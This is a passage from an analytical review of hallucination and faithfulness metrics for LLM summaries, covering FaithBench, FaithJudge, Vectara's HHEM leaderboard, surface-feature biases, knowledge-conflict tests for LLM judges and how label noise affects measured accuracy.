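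The last three detectors had already lost between 8 and 20 points on the unfiltered LLM summaries, so the table contains evidence against transfer for smaller trained detectors. But that evidence comes from RAGTruth and TofuEval, which also differ from AggreFact in their sources and annotators. Length may also matter, since AlignScore scored 72.6 on single sentences from TofuEval's meeting summaries in *MiniCheck*'s tests, compared with 57.4 on whole summaries here.

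Splitting summaries into claims raised the trained detectors' scores on FaithBench, from 52.6 to 66.7 for HHEM-2.1-Open and from 50.3 to 62.8 for AlignScore-large. HHEM may have gained partly because its outputs no longer matched those used to select the passages, but AlignScore also improved, and its outputs were not used in the selection. The detectors' near-chance scores without splitting therefore depend partly on how people use them.

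GPT-4o's score of 62.5 here is also 6 points higher than in Bao and colleagues' table. Tamber and colleagues took the majority label for each summary instead of the worst, and left out the benign and questionable summaries.

### FaithJudge and its annotated examples

Tamber and colleagues reached 84.0% on FaithBench with FaithJudge, which prompts an LLM to judge a summary. The prompt includes other summaries of the same article, along with the errors that people marked in them, the related source passages and the labels. For each summary in the test, the judge saw the other nine annotated summaries of that article.

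| Balanced accuracy on FaithBench, % | Best result without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |

Using o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model run at high reasoning effort, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. It also passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries and 29 of the 67 questionable ones. If benign summaries count as faithful and questionable ones as unfaithful, as Bao and colleagues grouped them, its balanced accuracy was about 78%.

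Several LLMs may make the same mistake about an article. If annotators have already marked, in one summary, the claim that "Hourglass" is on James Taylor's album, the judge needs only to recognise it in another. The annotated examples also show how the annotators classified borderline statements. FaithJudge caught more errors as the number of examples increased, but passed a slightly smaller share of faithful summaries. Giving the judge annotated summaries of *other* articles would help show how much of the gain comes from examples of the annotators' standards and how much from having the article's errors already marked.

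The 84.0% doesn't apply to a new article, because someone would first have to collect and label several summaries of it. Without labelled summaries, the comparable figure for o3-mini-high is 68.8%, also measured on unusually difficult passages. An editor can't use FaithJudge to check one summary of today's news, but it suits a leaderboard, where new LLMs keep summarising the same articles. Even there, a new model could make errors that none of the earlier ten made, and the labelled summaries would help less with those.

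Tamber and colleagues intend FaithJudge for ranking LLMs. Of the 45 pairs formed by ten LLMs, it ordered 6 differently from the human labels when all three kinds of error counted, while Vectara's HHEM-based leaderboard ordered 16 differently. However, Bao and colleagues' table shows only 5 reversed pairs between an earlier version of that leaderboard and the human labels. Different ways of combining annotators' labels may explain part of this discrepancy, as may updates to the leaderboard. Whatever the cause, the lower count makes FaithJudge's advantage over HHEM in ranking LLMs less certain.

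### A judge from 2026

FaithBench is still difficult for newer judges. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, tested a faithfulness judge that argues with itself before giving its confidence and is warned against overconfidence. Its AUC on FaithBench was 70.7%. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful summaries are each normally distributed with equal variance, that corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 65% at the best threshold, which would be close to the best zero-shot results from 2025.

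SANE is a program that generates tests for judges. It alters a summary in a way that should raise, lower or preserve its faithfulness score and checks whether the judge responds correctly. Ludwick and Hsiao started from 1,200 examples, half from AggreFact's fine-tuned summaries and half from TofuEval's LLM summaries. They ranked eleven LLM judges on these tests and on 777 FaithBench examples, and the rank correlation was 0.85.

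This is encouraging for the transfer of rankings, since tests built partly on old summaries predicted which judges would do best on newer and harder ones. But whether rankings transfer depends on the tests. A rival program, JRH, started from the same examples, yet its rank correlation with FaithBench was only 0.10. Its alterations come from a fixed list, and nearly all the judges passed them at similar rates. The study covers eleven judges and doesn't report separate results for the two kinds of summary, so it can't show whether the half from fine-tuned summarisers would have predicted the ranking on its own.

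### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has used HHEM to rank LLMs since 2023. Each model summarises the same articles, and its hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM flags. The original leaderboard used about 1,000 fairly short articles, and the best models eventually became hard to tell apart. In a copy of the August 2025 rankings on Ecosyste.ms, the leading models have hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.1%.

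In late 2025, Vectara replaced these with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara now prompts models not to infer anything or use their own knowledge, and to keep each summary within 20% of the article's length. A commercial version of HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

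Rates rose sharply, and some of the most capable models did badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. The pattern continued into 2026. CodingFleet (2026) lists a May snapshot with rates of 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. According to DEV.co, the leaderboard had moved to HHEM-2.3 by then.

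More capable models may really add more inferences, as GPT-4 did with "their son Johnny". But the published rates are the share of summaries that HHEM flags, and ranking models by them assumes that HHEM and its threshold work equally well on every model's writing. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro were each unfaithful in 3% of summaries and HHEM flagged 70% of those. False-alarm rates of 1.2% for the first and 11.9% for the second would then produce the published 3.3% and 13.6%. That is a large difference in false-alarm rates, but the trained metrics' false-alarm rates on UniSumEval's long documents also varied widely with the summariser.

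Having people label a few hundred flagged summaries from each model would show how many of the flags are correct. Outside researchers can't easily do this, because Vectara keeps the articles private to stop developers from tuning models to them.

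## Tests of whether metrics rely on surface features

A detector such as HHEM could raise more false alarms for one model than for another if its scores depend partly on writing style. Benchmark results could fail to transfer to LLMs for the same reason. If a metric gives higher scores to summaries that reuse the source's wording, and LLMs reword more without making more errors, their summaries will get lower scores.

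The usefulness of such a cue varies between sets of summaries. *FEQA* (2020) found that measures of word overlap correlated with human judgements of faithfulness on CNN/DM but not on XSum, where summaries reword more. The cue can still be useful when an LLM wrote the summary, as copying tracked the experts' labels on news in the study of news, bills and medical papers.

Current metrics also seem sensitive to rewording. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five of them on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text and against text that draws on distant parts of the source.

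### Predicting faithfulness without reading for meaning

Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network, the shallow classifier, to test how well surface features alone can predict human labels. Its inputs were six numbers about each summary: its overlap with the source in two-word sequences, the share of its names and other entities that appear in the source, the similarity of its sentences to their closest source sentences, its share of new words, its share of new sentences, and the ratio of the source's length to the summary's. Swapping a sentence's subject and object would reverse its meaning but hardly change these numbers.

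The first version of the study, from 2024, compared the classifier with six metrics on datasets outside the classifier's training data. UniEval is a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary, and ChatGPT-DA here means GPT-4 prompted for a consistency score. In a second experiment, Ramprasad and Wallace trained networks on the same six numbers to predict each metric's score instead of the human label. The last column gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

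| | AUC, documents | AUC, query-focused | AUC, dialogue | Predictability of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 81.6 | 80.4 | 58.1 | 0.52 |
| SummaC-Conv | 81.3 | 84.0 | 53.1 | 0.66 |
| UniEval | 79.3 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 0.41 |
| MiniCheck | 86.4 | 90.0 | 74.2 | 0.56 |
| AlignScore | 86.9 | 91.3 | 74.4 | 0.55 |
| ChatGPT-DA | 85.5 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 0.46 |
| Shallow classifier | 76.4 | 84.1 | 64.0 | – |

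The classifier came last on summaries of documents, but it matched or beat QuestEval and SummaC-Conv on the other two kinds of summary. MiniCheck, AlignScore and ChatGPT-DA beat it on all three kinds, by 5 to 11 points. The classifier and all six metrics did worst on dialogue.

Ramprasad and Wallace point out that these results don't prove that the metrics use these features. Even a perfect metric's scores would be partly predictable from the features, because the features predict the labels. Some of the features are also reasonable evidence about faithfulness, since a summary that names someone the source never mentions has probably added something. Predictability is a poor guide to quality in this table, since MiniCheck and AlignScore have the highest AUCs but their scores are more predictable than UniEval's.

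### Easy, medium and hard cases

The November 2025 revision uses the classifier differently, in a design closer to a test of transfer. Ramprasad and Wallace trained the classifier mainly on AggreFact, adding only the LLM summaries of BBC articles from the GenAudit dataset. They then applied it to newer data, including LLM-AggreFact's LLM-written datasets, the GPT-4 and Alpaca dialogue summaries, and the rest of GenAudit. The test data also included one older set, the BART-based dialogue summaries in FacEval.

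The classifier gives each summary a probability of being faithful, and its confidence is how far that probability is from 0.5. Ramprasad and Wallace used this confidence and the human label to sort the test items into three groups.

| | Confidence in the top 80% | Confidence in the bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction matches the human label | Easy | Medium |
| Prediction contradicts the human label | Hard | Medium |

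All six metrics had their highest AUC on the easy cases. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv had a sharply lower AUC on the medium and hard cases. UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA (now using GPT-4o-mini) kept more of their AUC on the medium cases but also performed poorly on the hard ones. Of the six, UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA did best on the hard cases.

The fall in AUC on hard cases is partly a result of how the cases were sorted. The hard group contains the cases the classifier got wrong, so the classifier scores every faithful summary in it below every unfaithful one. Its AUC is therefore 0% in the hard group and 100% in the easy group. Any metric whose scores are even loosely related to the classifier's will then do worse on hard cases. Suppose a metric has an overall AUC of 92%, the classifier is right 75% of the time, and their scores have a correlation of 0.3 among summaries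 with the same label. If the scores are normally distributed, the metric's AUC is about 95% where the classifier is right and 82% where it is wrong.

That relation could arise because the metrics rely on surface cues, as Ramprasad and Wallace suspect, or because some summaries really are harder to judge. Typical hard cases are an unfaithful summary that copies a sentence but changes one date, and a faithful one that condenses a paragraph into new words, both of which a careful human reader would also find harder.

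Labelling mistakes are also more common in the hard group, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and the classifier predicts the true label 75% of the time, about 14% of the labels that differ from its predictions are wrong, compared with 2% of those that match.

The results therefore show that metrics do worse where old surface cues are wrong. Transfer depends partly on whether the cues are wrong more often in LLM summaries. For example, a metric might be right on 85% of summaries when the cues are right and 55% when they are wrong. If the cues are right for 80% of old summaries and 60% of new ones, the metric's accuracy falls from 79% to 73%. If they are right equally often for both, this effect doesn't lower its accuracy, however badly it does when the cues are wrong. Measuring the effect would require sorting held-out old summaries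 in the same way, then comparing how often the cues are wrong in old and new summaries and the metrics' AUC within each group. The study doesn't make that comparison, and many of its test items are answers to questions or single claims, not summaries.

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

Editing a summary gives better evidence about cause, because the source and most of the text stay the same. The pairs of original and edited summaries for this test come from *GenAudit* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool that suggests corrections to LLM output. Eight models, from Falcon-7B to GPT-4, summarised 30 documents each from BBC news, Reddit posts and transcripts of visits to the doctor. Annotators accepted or rejected the tool's suggestions, then fixed any remaining errors with as few changes as possible. In an example from the tool's training data, a claim lists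 "Blue Story" (2018) and "The Old Guard" (2020) among an actor's films. The source supports only the first title, so the corrected claim keeps that title and drops the second film and both years.

The tool's checking model was trained on summaries of Wikipedia articles whose errors people had corrected. It caught 76% of the wrong words in held-out summaries of that kind, but only 40% in the LLM summaries. The LLM summaries also covered different subject matter, which seems to affect the results about as much as the choice of writer. The share caught ranged from 24% in Mistral-7B's summaries to 57% in GPT-4's, and from 23% in summaries of Reddit posts to 55% in summaries of BBC articles.

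Ramprasad and Wallace compared each metric's score on faulty GenAudit summaries before and after humans corrected them. They also had a GPT model rewrite the faulty summaries in eight ways that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, shortening, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good metric's score should rise after a correction and stay about the same after a rewrite.

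- **QuestEval** showed no meaningful rise after corrections.
- **SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore** were too sensitive to harmless rewrites, and for some metrics a rewrite moved the score more than a correction did.
- **MiniCheck** responded to corrections, but it and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite used a negation with the same meaning.
- **ChatGPT-DA** consistently scored the corrected version higher and changed little after rewrites, apart from some sensitivity to negation.

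QuestEval's failure is probably not a failure of transfer, because on dialogue summaries from fine-tuned systems it had also scored the faulty version above the corrected one at least as often as the reverse.

One of the eight edits adds an irrelevant sentence from the source. Every metric except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA gave higher scores after this edit, often by as much as after a real correction. For metrics that average sentence scores, this follows from the averaging. If three sentences score 1, 1 and 0, adding a fourth that scores 1 raises the average from 0.67 to 0.75. The higher score is correct if faithfulness means the share of supported sentences, but the summary has not improved if faithfulness means that the whole summary is free of errors.

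Sentences with no content can have the same effect. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding some stock sentences about the summary or its source raised a summary's scores on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.1 to 0.15. The same sentences hardly affected QuestEval scores and lowered ChatGPT-DA scores. An unrelated platitude lowered scores on all six metrics, so padding alone doesn't raise them. On 115 document-summary pairs, the effect of the stock sentences was at least comparable to the average score difference between larger and smaller summarisers. GPT-3 wrote phrases about "the article" unprompted, so this kind of habit could change a model's ranking.

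These experiments are good evidence that several metrics' scores depend on things other than whether the source supports the summary. However, a GPT rewrite may occasionally introduce a real error, and Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of the rewrites. The paired edits also cover only LLM summaries, so they can't show whether rewording BART summaries would change the same metrics' scores less.

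### Judges with knowledge of their own

ChatGPT-DA did best in the editing tests, but an LLM judge's scores may depend on what the model learned in training instead of on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested for this with ConflictBank, which contains claims from Wikipedia, false versions of those claims, and articles altered to agree with the false versions. GPT-4o-mini scored a supported and an unsupported summary against each article.

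| Source article | Supported summary | Unsupported summary | Unsupported one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | False | 0.2% |
| Altered | False | True | about 3% |

The average gap between the two scores also narrowed when the article was false. In the abstract of the published version, Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that the judge "likely relies more on parametric knowledge" (what it learned in training) "than on the provided source". The figures don't support that, because a judge that relied more on its own knowledge would prefer the true summary in most of the altered cases, and this one did so in about 3%.

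A fact added to a summary is usually missing from the source rather than contradicted by it, and ConflictBank doesn't cover that case. If LLMs add more true background than BART did, and a judge accepts it because it is true, the judge will catch a smaller share of the unsupported statements in LLM summaries than in BART's. Word overlap would have the opposite weakness, since it penalises new words whether or not the statements containing them are true.

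Newer judges vary widely in how well they follow a source they disagree with. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen LLMs grade answers to quiz questions against an answer key, then replaced the correct keys with wrong ones. For example, they might replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper (a plausible swap) or an unrelated person (a random swap). The judges were still supposed to grade by the key. The table shows how many points of accuracy they lost or gained with the wrong keys on two of the four question sets.

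| Change in accuracy, points | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −59.8 | −13.2 | −13.5 | −0.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | −49.3 | −19.1 | −13.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | −13.8 | −3.5 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | −48.7 | −22.0 | −27.1 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The judges most often erred by rejecting an answer that matched the false key. When the new key agreed with the judge's own answer, the loss almost vanished, so the judges could do the task. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

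Lee and colleagues describe it as a fundamental limitation that larger models don't overcome. That holds within the Qwen family, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version. The result also may not fully carry over to summaries, because a short answer key gives a judge much less information than an article that repeats and explains the disputed fact.

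*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (September 2026) tested newer judges on a task closer to summarisation and found small effects. LLMs wrote text from 912 matched sets of factual, fictional and counterfactual data, and Kimi and DeepSeek models scored the results from 1 to 5. Kimi's faithfulness scores were 0.049 lower for counterfactual input than for factual input, and DeepSeek's were 0.177 lower. Part of these gaps may reflect worse writing rather than biased judging, since both judges also gave the counterfactual texts lower marks for fluency.

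## Disputed human labels on newer summaries

A summary sentence can be true, and obvious to an informed reader, even if the source doesn't state it. Annotators disagree about whether such sentences are faithful, but most benchmarks record only one label and count a metric as wrong if it gives the other. If labels on LLM summaries contain more mistakes than labels on older summaries, or follow a stricter rule, a metric's measured accuracy can fall even though the metric is no worse.

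### VeriGray's labels for disputed sentences

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave disputed sentences separate labels. Their benchmark, VeriGray, takes its documents and some of its summaries from FaithBench, whose four labels they considered too vague. They discarded those labels and added summaries by three newer models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students labelled every sentence, citing a web page for each one that depended on outside knowledge.

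Two of the classes cover disputes:

- **Out-Dependent** sentences follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. An article reports that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary has him winning the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but other readers could not get this from the article.
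- **Ambiguous** sentences have two readings that deserve different labels. One summary states that a factory was relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if the date applies only to the protests, but not if it also applies to the move.

A circumstantial inference such as "their son Johnny" would probably count as an ordinary error in VeriGray, since no outside source confirms it.

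About 74% of the sentences were faithful, 15% were unfaithful, 9% were Out-Dependent and under 1% were Ambiguous. The rest stated no facts. Among the newest summarisers, GPT-5 had errors in 6% of its sentences and Qwen3-8B in 32%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 3%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 had the most disputed sentences, at 16% each. GPT-5's error rate rises from 6% to 22% if disputed sentences count as errors. All these rates come from FaithBench's passages, which are unusually difficult.

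Ding and colleagues first tested detectors without the disputed sentences, using balanced accuracy. They then included those sentences and measured ranking loss, the share of differently labelled sentence pairs that a detector puts in the wrong order, with ties counting as half. The correct order places Out-Dependent sentences below supported ones and above errors.

| | Errors caught, % | Balanced accuracy without disputed sentences, % | Ranking loss with disputed sentences, % |
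|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 72.0 | 83.6 | 31.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 82.5 | 32.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7 | 79.3 | 33.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 48.0 | 73.1 | 37.5 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 25.7 | 60.8 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3 | 60.4 | 44.3 |
| INFUSE | 38.0 | 46.8 | 52.1 |

A lower ranking loss is better, and guessing gives 50%. Given the published class shares, even a perfect yes-or-no detector would score about 17%, because it can't separate degrees of support. The best eight of the 15 detectors rank in the same order on both measures, so including the disputed sentences hardly changed the ranking here.

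GPT-5's lead may be partly due to the labelling process. Annotators rechecked sentences when LLMs disagreed with the draft labels, and GPT-5 was one of the five LLMs used, so the final labels may favour its judgements. DeepSeek-R1 was not one of the five and still scored 79.3%.

A yes/no benchmark has to label the disputed sentences as either faithful or unfaithful, and this choice can change which detector ranks first. The LLM judges mostly labelled Out-Dependent sentences faithful. Suppose GPT-5 flags a quarter of them and a stricter metric flags three-quarters. The stricter metric catches 71% of clear errors, as GPT-5 does, but passes only 90% of supported sentences, compared with 94% for GPT-5.

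| Balanced accuracy, % | Disputed sentences left out | Counted as errors | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 73.9 | 81.5 |
| Stricter metric | 80.5 | 81.3 | 77.0 |

If an old benchmark counted such sentences as errors and a new one accepted them, the ranking of the two would reverse without any change in how they work.

### Adjudicators who saw the models' answers

Researchers can also ask people to review cases where metrics and labels disagree. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 1,600 summaries in SummEval and the 235 in QAGS-C, the CNN/DailyMail part of the dataset that AggreFact calls Wang'20. Both contain summaries by older systems. Two of the researchers then decided cases where the two models and the original label didn't all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and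 the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

Under the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. The estimated gains on SummEval were 2.3 and 3.8 points.

The adjudicators saw each model's reasoning and the passage it objected to, and no one judged the same cases without that information. At least one model had marked a passage in 101 of the 141 cases (counts calculated from the published percentages), and the adjudicators found an error in 94 of those. In the other 40 cases, only the original label indicated an error, and the adjudicators found none in 27. The models may have been right, but their marked passages and confident explanations may also have influenced the adjudicators, as Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge. When the adjudicators couldn't agree, they settled the label by a majority of five votes, two of which came from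 the models under test.

Some of the gain came from how the researchers chose cases to review. They reopened only cases that at least one model had got wrong under the original label, and GPT-5 Mini had been right in only 8 of the 41 QAGS-C cases. If the adjudicators had decided each case by coin toss, GPT-5 Mini would have been right in about 20, and its accuracy would have risen by 5.3 points. It actually rose by 4.3. Gemini's accuracy rose by 8.5 points, compared with 3.6 from coin tosses, so only Gemini gained more than chance would produce.

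In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had two experts judge summaries without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. Their material included a sample of 160 of the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled. A group of four LLMs gave a different verdict from 39% of these labels, and the experts judged 17% of all the labels to be wrong, so they sided with the LLMs in about 43% of the disputes. Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators sided with the two models in 70 of the 84 cases (83%) where both opposed the original label. The difference between the two rates can't measure how much the models' explanations persuaded these adjudicators, because Atasoy and colleagues used much stronger models and different summaries. Showing the explanations to a random half of the adjudicators would measure this directly.

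Nahum and colleagues also found that correcting the labels changed the ranking of detectors. Across the XSum sample and three datasets from other tasks, a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the original labels fell from second to eighth of nine. GPT-4o, which was not used to find these label errors, improved from an AUC of 81% to 91%. The DeBERTa model had probably learned some of the labels' mistakes. If so, its score on the old labels would overstate its accuracy on any other data, including LLM summaries.

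LLM suggestions can also help people find errors that earlier annotators missed. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that the human explanations in DeFacto, an earlier summarisation dataset, often left out errors. The paper's annotators reviewed candidate errors proposed by an LLM and agreed with each other 88% of the time on 150 examples. This agreement shows consistency, but the suggestions could have swayed both annotators the same way.

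### Relabelling LLM-AggreFact

*Verifying the Verifiers* provides a direct comparison of label quality on old and new summaries. The researchers sampled 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, with roughly equal numbers labelled supported and unsupported. They used LLMs to select 344 examples with suspect labels, then reviewed those themselves. They judged 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the full sample. The table shows the datasets most relevant to summaries.

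| | Written by | Supported, before and after | Unsupported, before and after | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DM | Fine-tuned models | 47 → 62 | 47 → 21 | 12 |
| AggreFact, XSum | Fine-tuned models | 50 → 42 | 50 → 49 | 9 |
| TofuEval, interviews | LLMs | 50 → 56 | 50 → 31 | 13 |
| TofuEval, meetings | LLMs | 50 → 56 | 50 → 33 | 11 |
| RAGTruth | LLMs | 50 → 50 | 50 → 43 | 7 |

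Ambiguous cases were about as common in the two sets from fine-tuned summarisers (21) as in the two TofuEval sets (24). One in AggreFact's CNN/DM part depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, much as the Nicklaus example depends on knowing about green jackets. Disputes over outside knowledge therefore arise with summaries from fine-tuned models as well as those from LLMs.

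The least reliable labels were the "unsupported" ones on CNN/DM, of which at most 21 out of 47 survived. A perfect metric that also flagged all 12 ambiguous summaries would catch at most 33 of the original 47, or 70%. Checkers' low catch rates on CNN/DM, such as GauntletScore's 33 out of 57, may therefore come partly from bad labels as well as from the length of the summaries. Bad labels could also partly explain why all 18 checkers in MiniCheck's tests scored higher on LLM outputs than on summaries from fine-tuned models.

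The comparison used only about 100 examples from each dataset, after the researchers filtered out roughly 45% of the candidates as unverifiable or too close to the source's wording. They warn against applying their combined 16% figure to the full datasets. They also read the LLMs' reasoning during their review, and they reviewed a label only when an LLM's verdict differed from it, so corrections could only move labels towards that verdict.

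After the corrections and the removal of ambiguous examples, Bespoke-MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine checkers. Its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI's o1 improved more, from 72.7 to 85.4. The researchers excluded the four LLMs that had helped select suspect labels from this ranking. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since other LLMs may make similar judgements.

### One bad sentence in a good summary

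A summary is usually considered unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often label a summary faithful if most of it is right. Zhang had led the work on DiverSumm, one of the benchmarks they tested.

They had five open LLMs judge every sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then took the minimum and the mean of the verdicts for each summary. The minimum follows the strict rule, under which one unfaithful verdict makes the whole summary unfaithful, while the mean gives partial credit. They then compared how strongly each score correlated with the human label.

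If the annotators were strict and the LLM judge were perfect, the minimum would match the human labels exactly, with a correlation of 1. In summaries of *M* sentences, each supported with probability *p*, the mean would correlate with the labels at

√(*M p*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1)))

For three sentences and *p* = 0.9, that is 0.95. So if the mean does as well as the minimum, that suggests annotators are averaging, as long as the judge makes few enough mistakes.

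The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the judges. The last two columns cover summaries that the benchmark labels faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. The researchers checked a sample of the sentences that all five flagged.

| | Judges for which the mean did better | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Share of faithful summaries flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed wrong |
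|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DM | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| Rest of LLM-AggreFact | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two clearest results are the least relevant to human labels on summaries. HaluEval labelled reference summaries as faithful and used ChatGPT to write unfaithful ones, so no annotator could have averaged anything. The second row consists mostly of answers to questions, because Zhang and colleagues excluded single-sentence items, which removed nearly all of TofuEval. In a sample from that row, 54% of the "sentences" were fragments or too unclear to label.

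On AggreFact's CNN/DM part, the evidence for averaging is weak. About 61% of its labels come from errors that annotators marked in particular sentences or passages, so overall impressions could have had little effect on those labels. The judges may also be too inaccurate for the test, which requires an error rate below 17.5% per sentence on this dataset. The five judges' estimated rates were 12% to 16%, but the upper ends of their 95% intervals were 22% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues write that the intervals are entirely below the limit, which contradicts their own table.

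That limit also assumes that a judge errs equally often on supported and unsupported sentences. Judges were prompted to reject a sentence when in doubt, so false alarms may be more common. A judge that wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences would fail 57% of fully faithful eight-sentence summaries under the strict rule, while their mean score would stay near 0.9. Such errors would favour the mean even if the annotators were strict.

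The confirmed errors are better evidence that some labels are wrong. One SummEval summary says Barcelona are six points clear, but the article says the manager is six games from the title. A metric that caught this error would score lower for disagreeing with the human label.

The results can't show whether averaging is more common on newer benchmarks. The two sets of human-labelled summaries, AggreFact's CNN/DM part and DiverSumm, consist mainly of output from older systems and gave similar mixed results.

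Zhang and colleagues did test LLM summaries, splitting TofuEval's sentences into an average of 4.7 smaller claims. For all five judges, averaging the claim scores matched the linguists' labels better than taking the lowest score. In 13.9% of the sentences labelled faithful, every judge rejected at least one claim. Manual review confirmed an error in 4 of 10 such sentences, including a council resolution with the wrong number. If that proportion held, about 5.6% of the sentences labelled faithful would contain an error. A perfect metric would flag these sentences, and the apparent false alarms would lower its measured balanced accuracy by only about 3 points.

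### Single annotators and crowds

Long sources make labelling harder. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 LLM answers to questions, each based on supplied documents of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If annotators chose between two labels and made independent mistakes, pairs who agreed would be right 92% of the time, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes. Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels per sentence to reduce the problem. TRIVIA+ contains answers instead of summaries, but annotators of long-document summaries also have to search a long text for support.

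The hotel study, *Real-World Summarization*, had much worse crowd labels. Its 124 crowd workers marked errors in short LLM-written highlights of hotels, and only 24% of them passed the attention checks. One check described a Dubai hotel as having views of the Hudson River. Company experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in a long description.

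Yet the same study found that simple word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgement, and a recent entailment model had one of 0.67. Those figures come from a separate, cleaner set of labels for 120 highlights. The researchers scored each highlight by the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. After they removed anyone who had failed an attention check, each highlight had 19 to 22 judgements.

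This result is a counterexample to the idea that simple metrics stop working on LLM text, and it suggests that poor labels in other studies may have hidden similar agreement. It doesn't extend to all older metrics, since an earlier entailment model correlated with the same judgements at only 0.08. Word overlap may also agree with people partly because both penalise rewording. If annotators tend to reject statements they can't find quickly, they will reject reworded ones more often.

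### How label noise can imitate a failure of transfer

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful summaries, and 15% of the labels in each class are flipped at random. A metric with a true balanced accuracy of 90% agrees with 90% of the correct labels and 10% of the flipped ones, so its measured balanced accuracy is

0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 10% = 78%

More generally, if a share *n* of the labels in each class is flipped,

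measured accuracy = 50% + (1 − 2*n*) × (true accuracy − 50%)

A metric with a true accuracy of 90% would score 86% on an old benchmark with 5% of its labels flipped and 78% on a new one with 15% flipped. The 8-point drop would come entirely from label noise, but could be mistaken for a failure of transfer. Noisier labels in the old benchmark can instead hide a real loss. If the old labels had 15% noise and the new ones 8%, a metric whose true accuracy fell from 90% to 85% would appear to improve from 78% to about 79%.

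Randomly flipping labels pulls every metric's measured accuracy towards 50% but keeps the metrics in order. With 15% of labels flipped, metrics with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 78% and 71%. Real labelling mistakes are rarely random, as Chen and colleagues' experiment on TRIVIA+ shows. They scored detectors against clean labels, labels with 15% flipped at random, labels with 15% replaced by dissenting annotators' labels, and labels written by an LLM, about a quarter of which were wrong.

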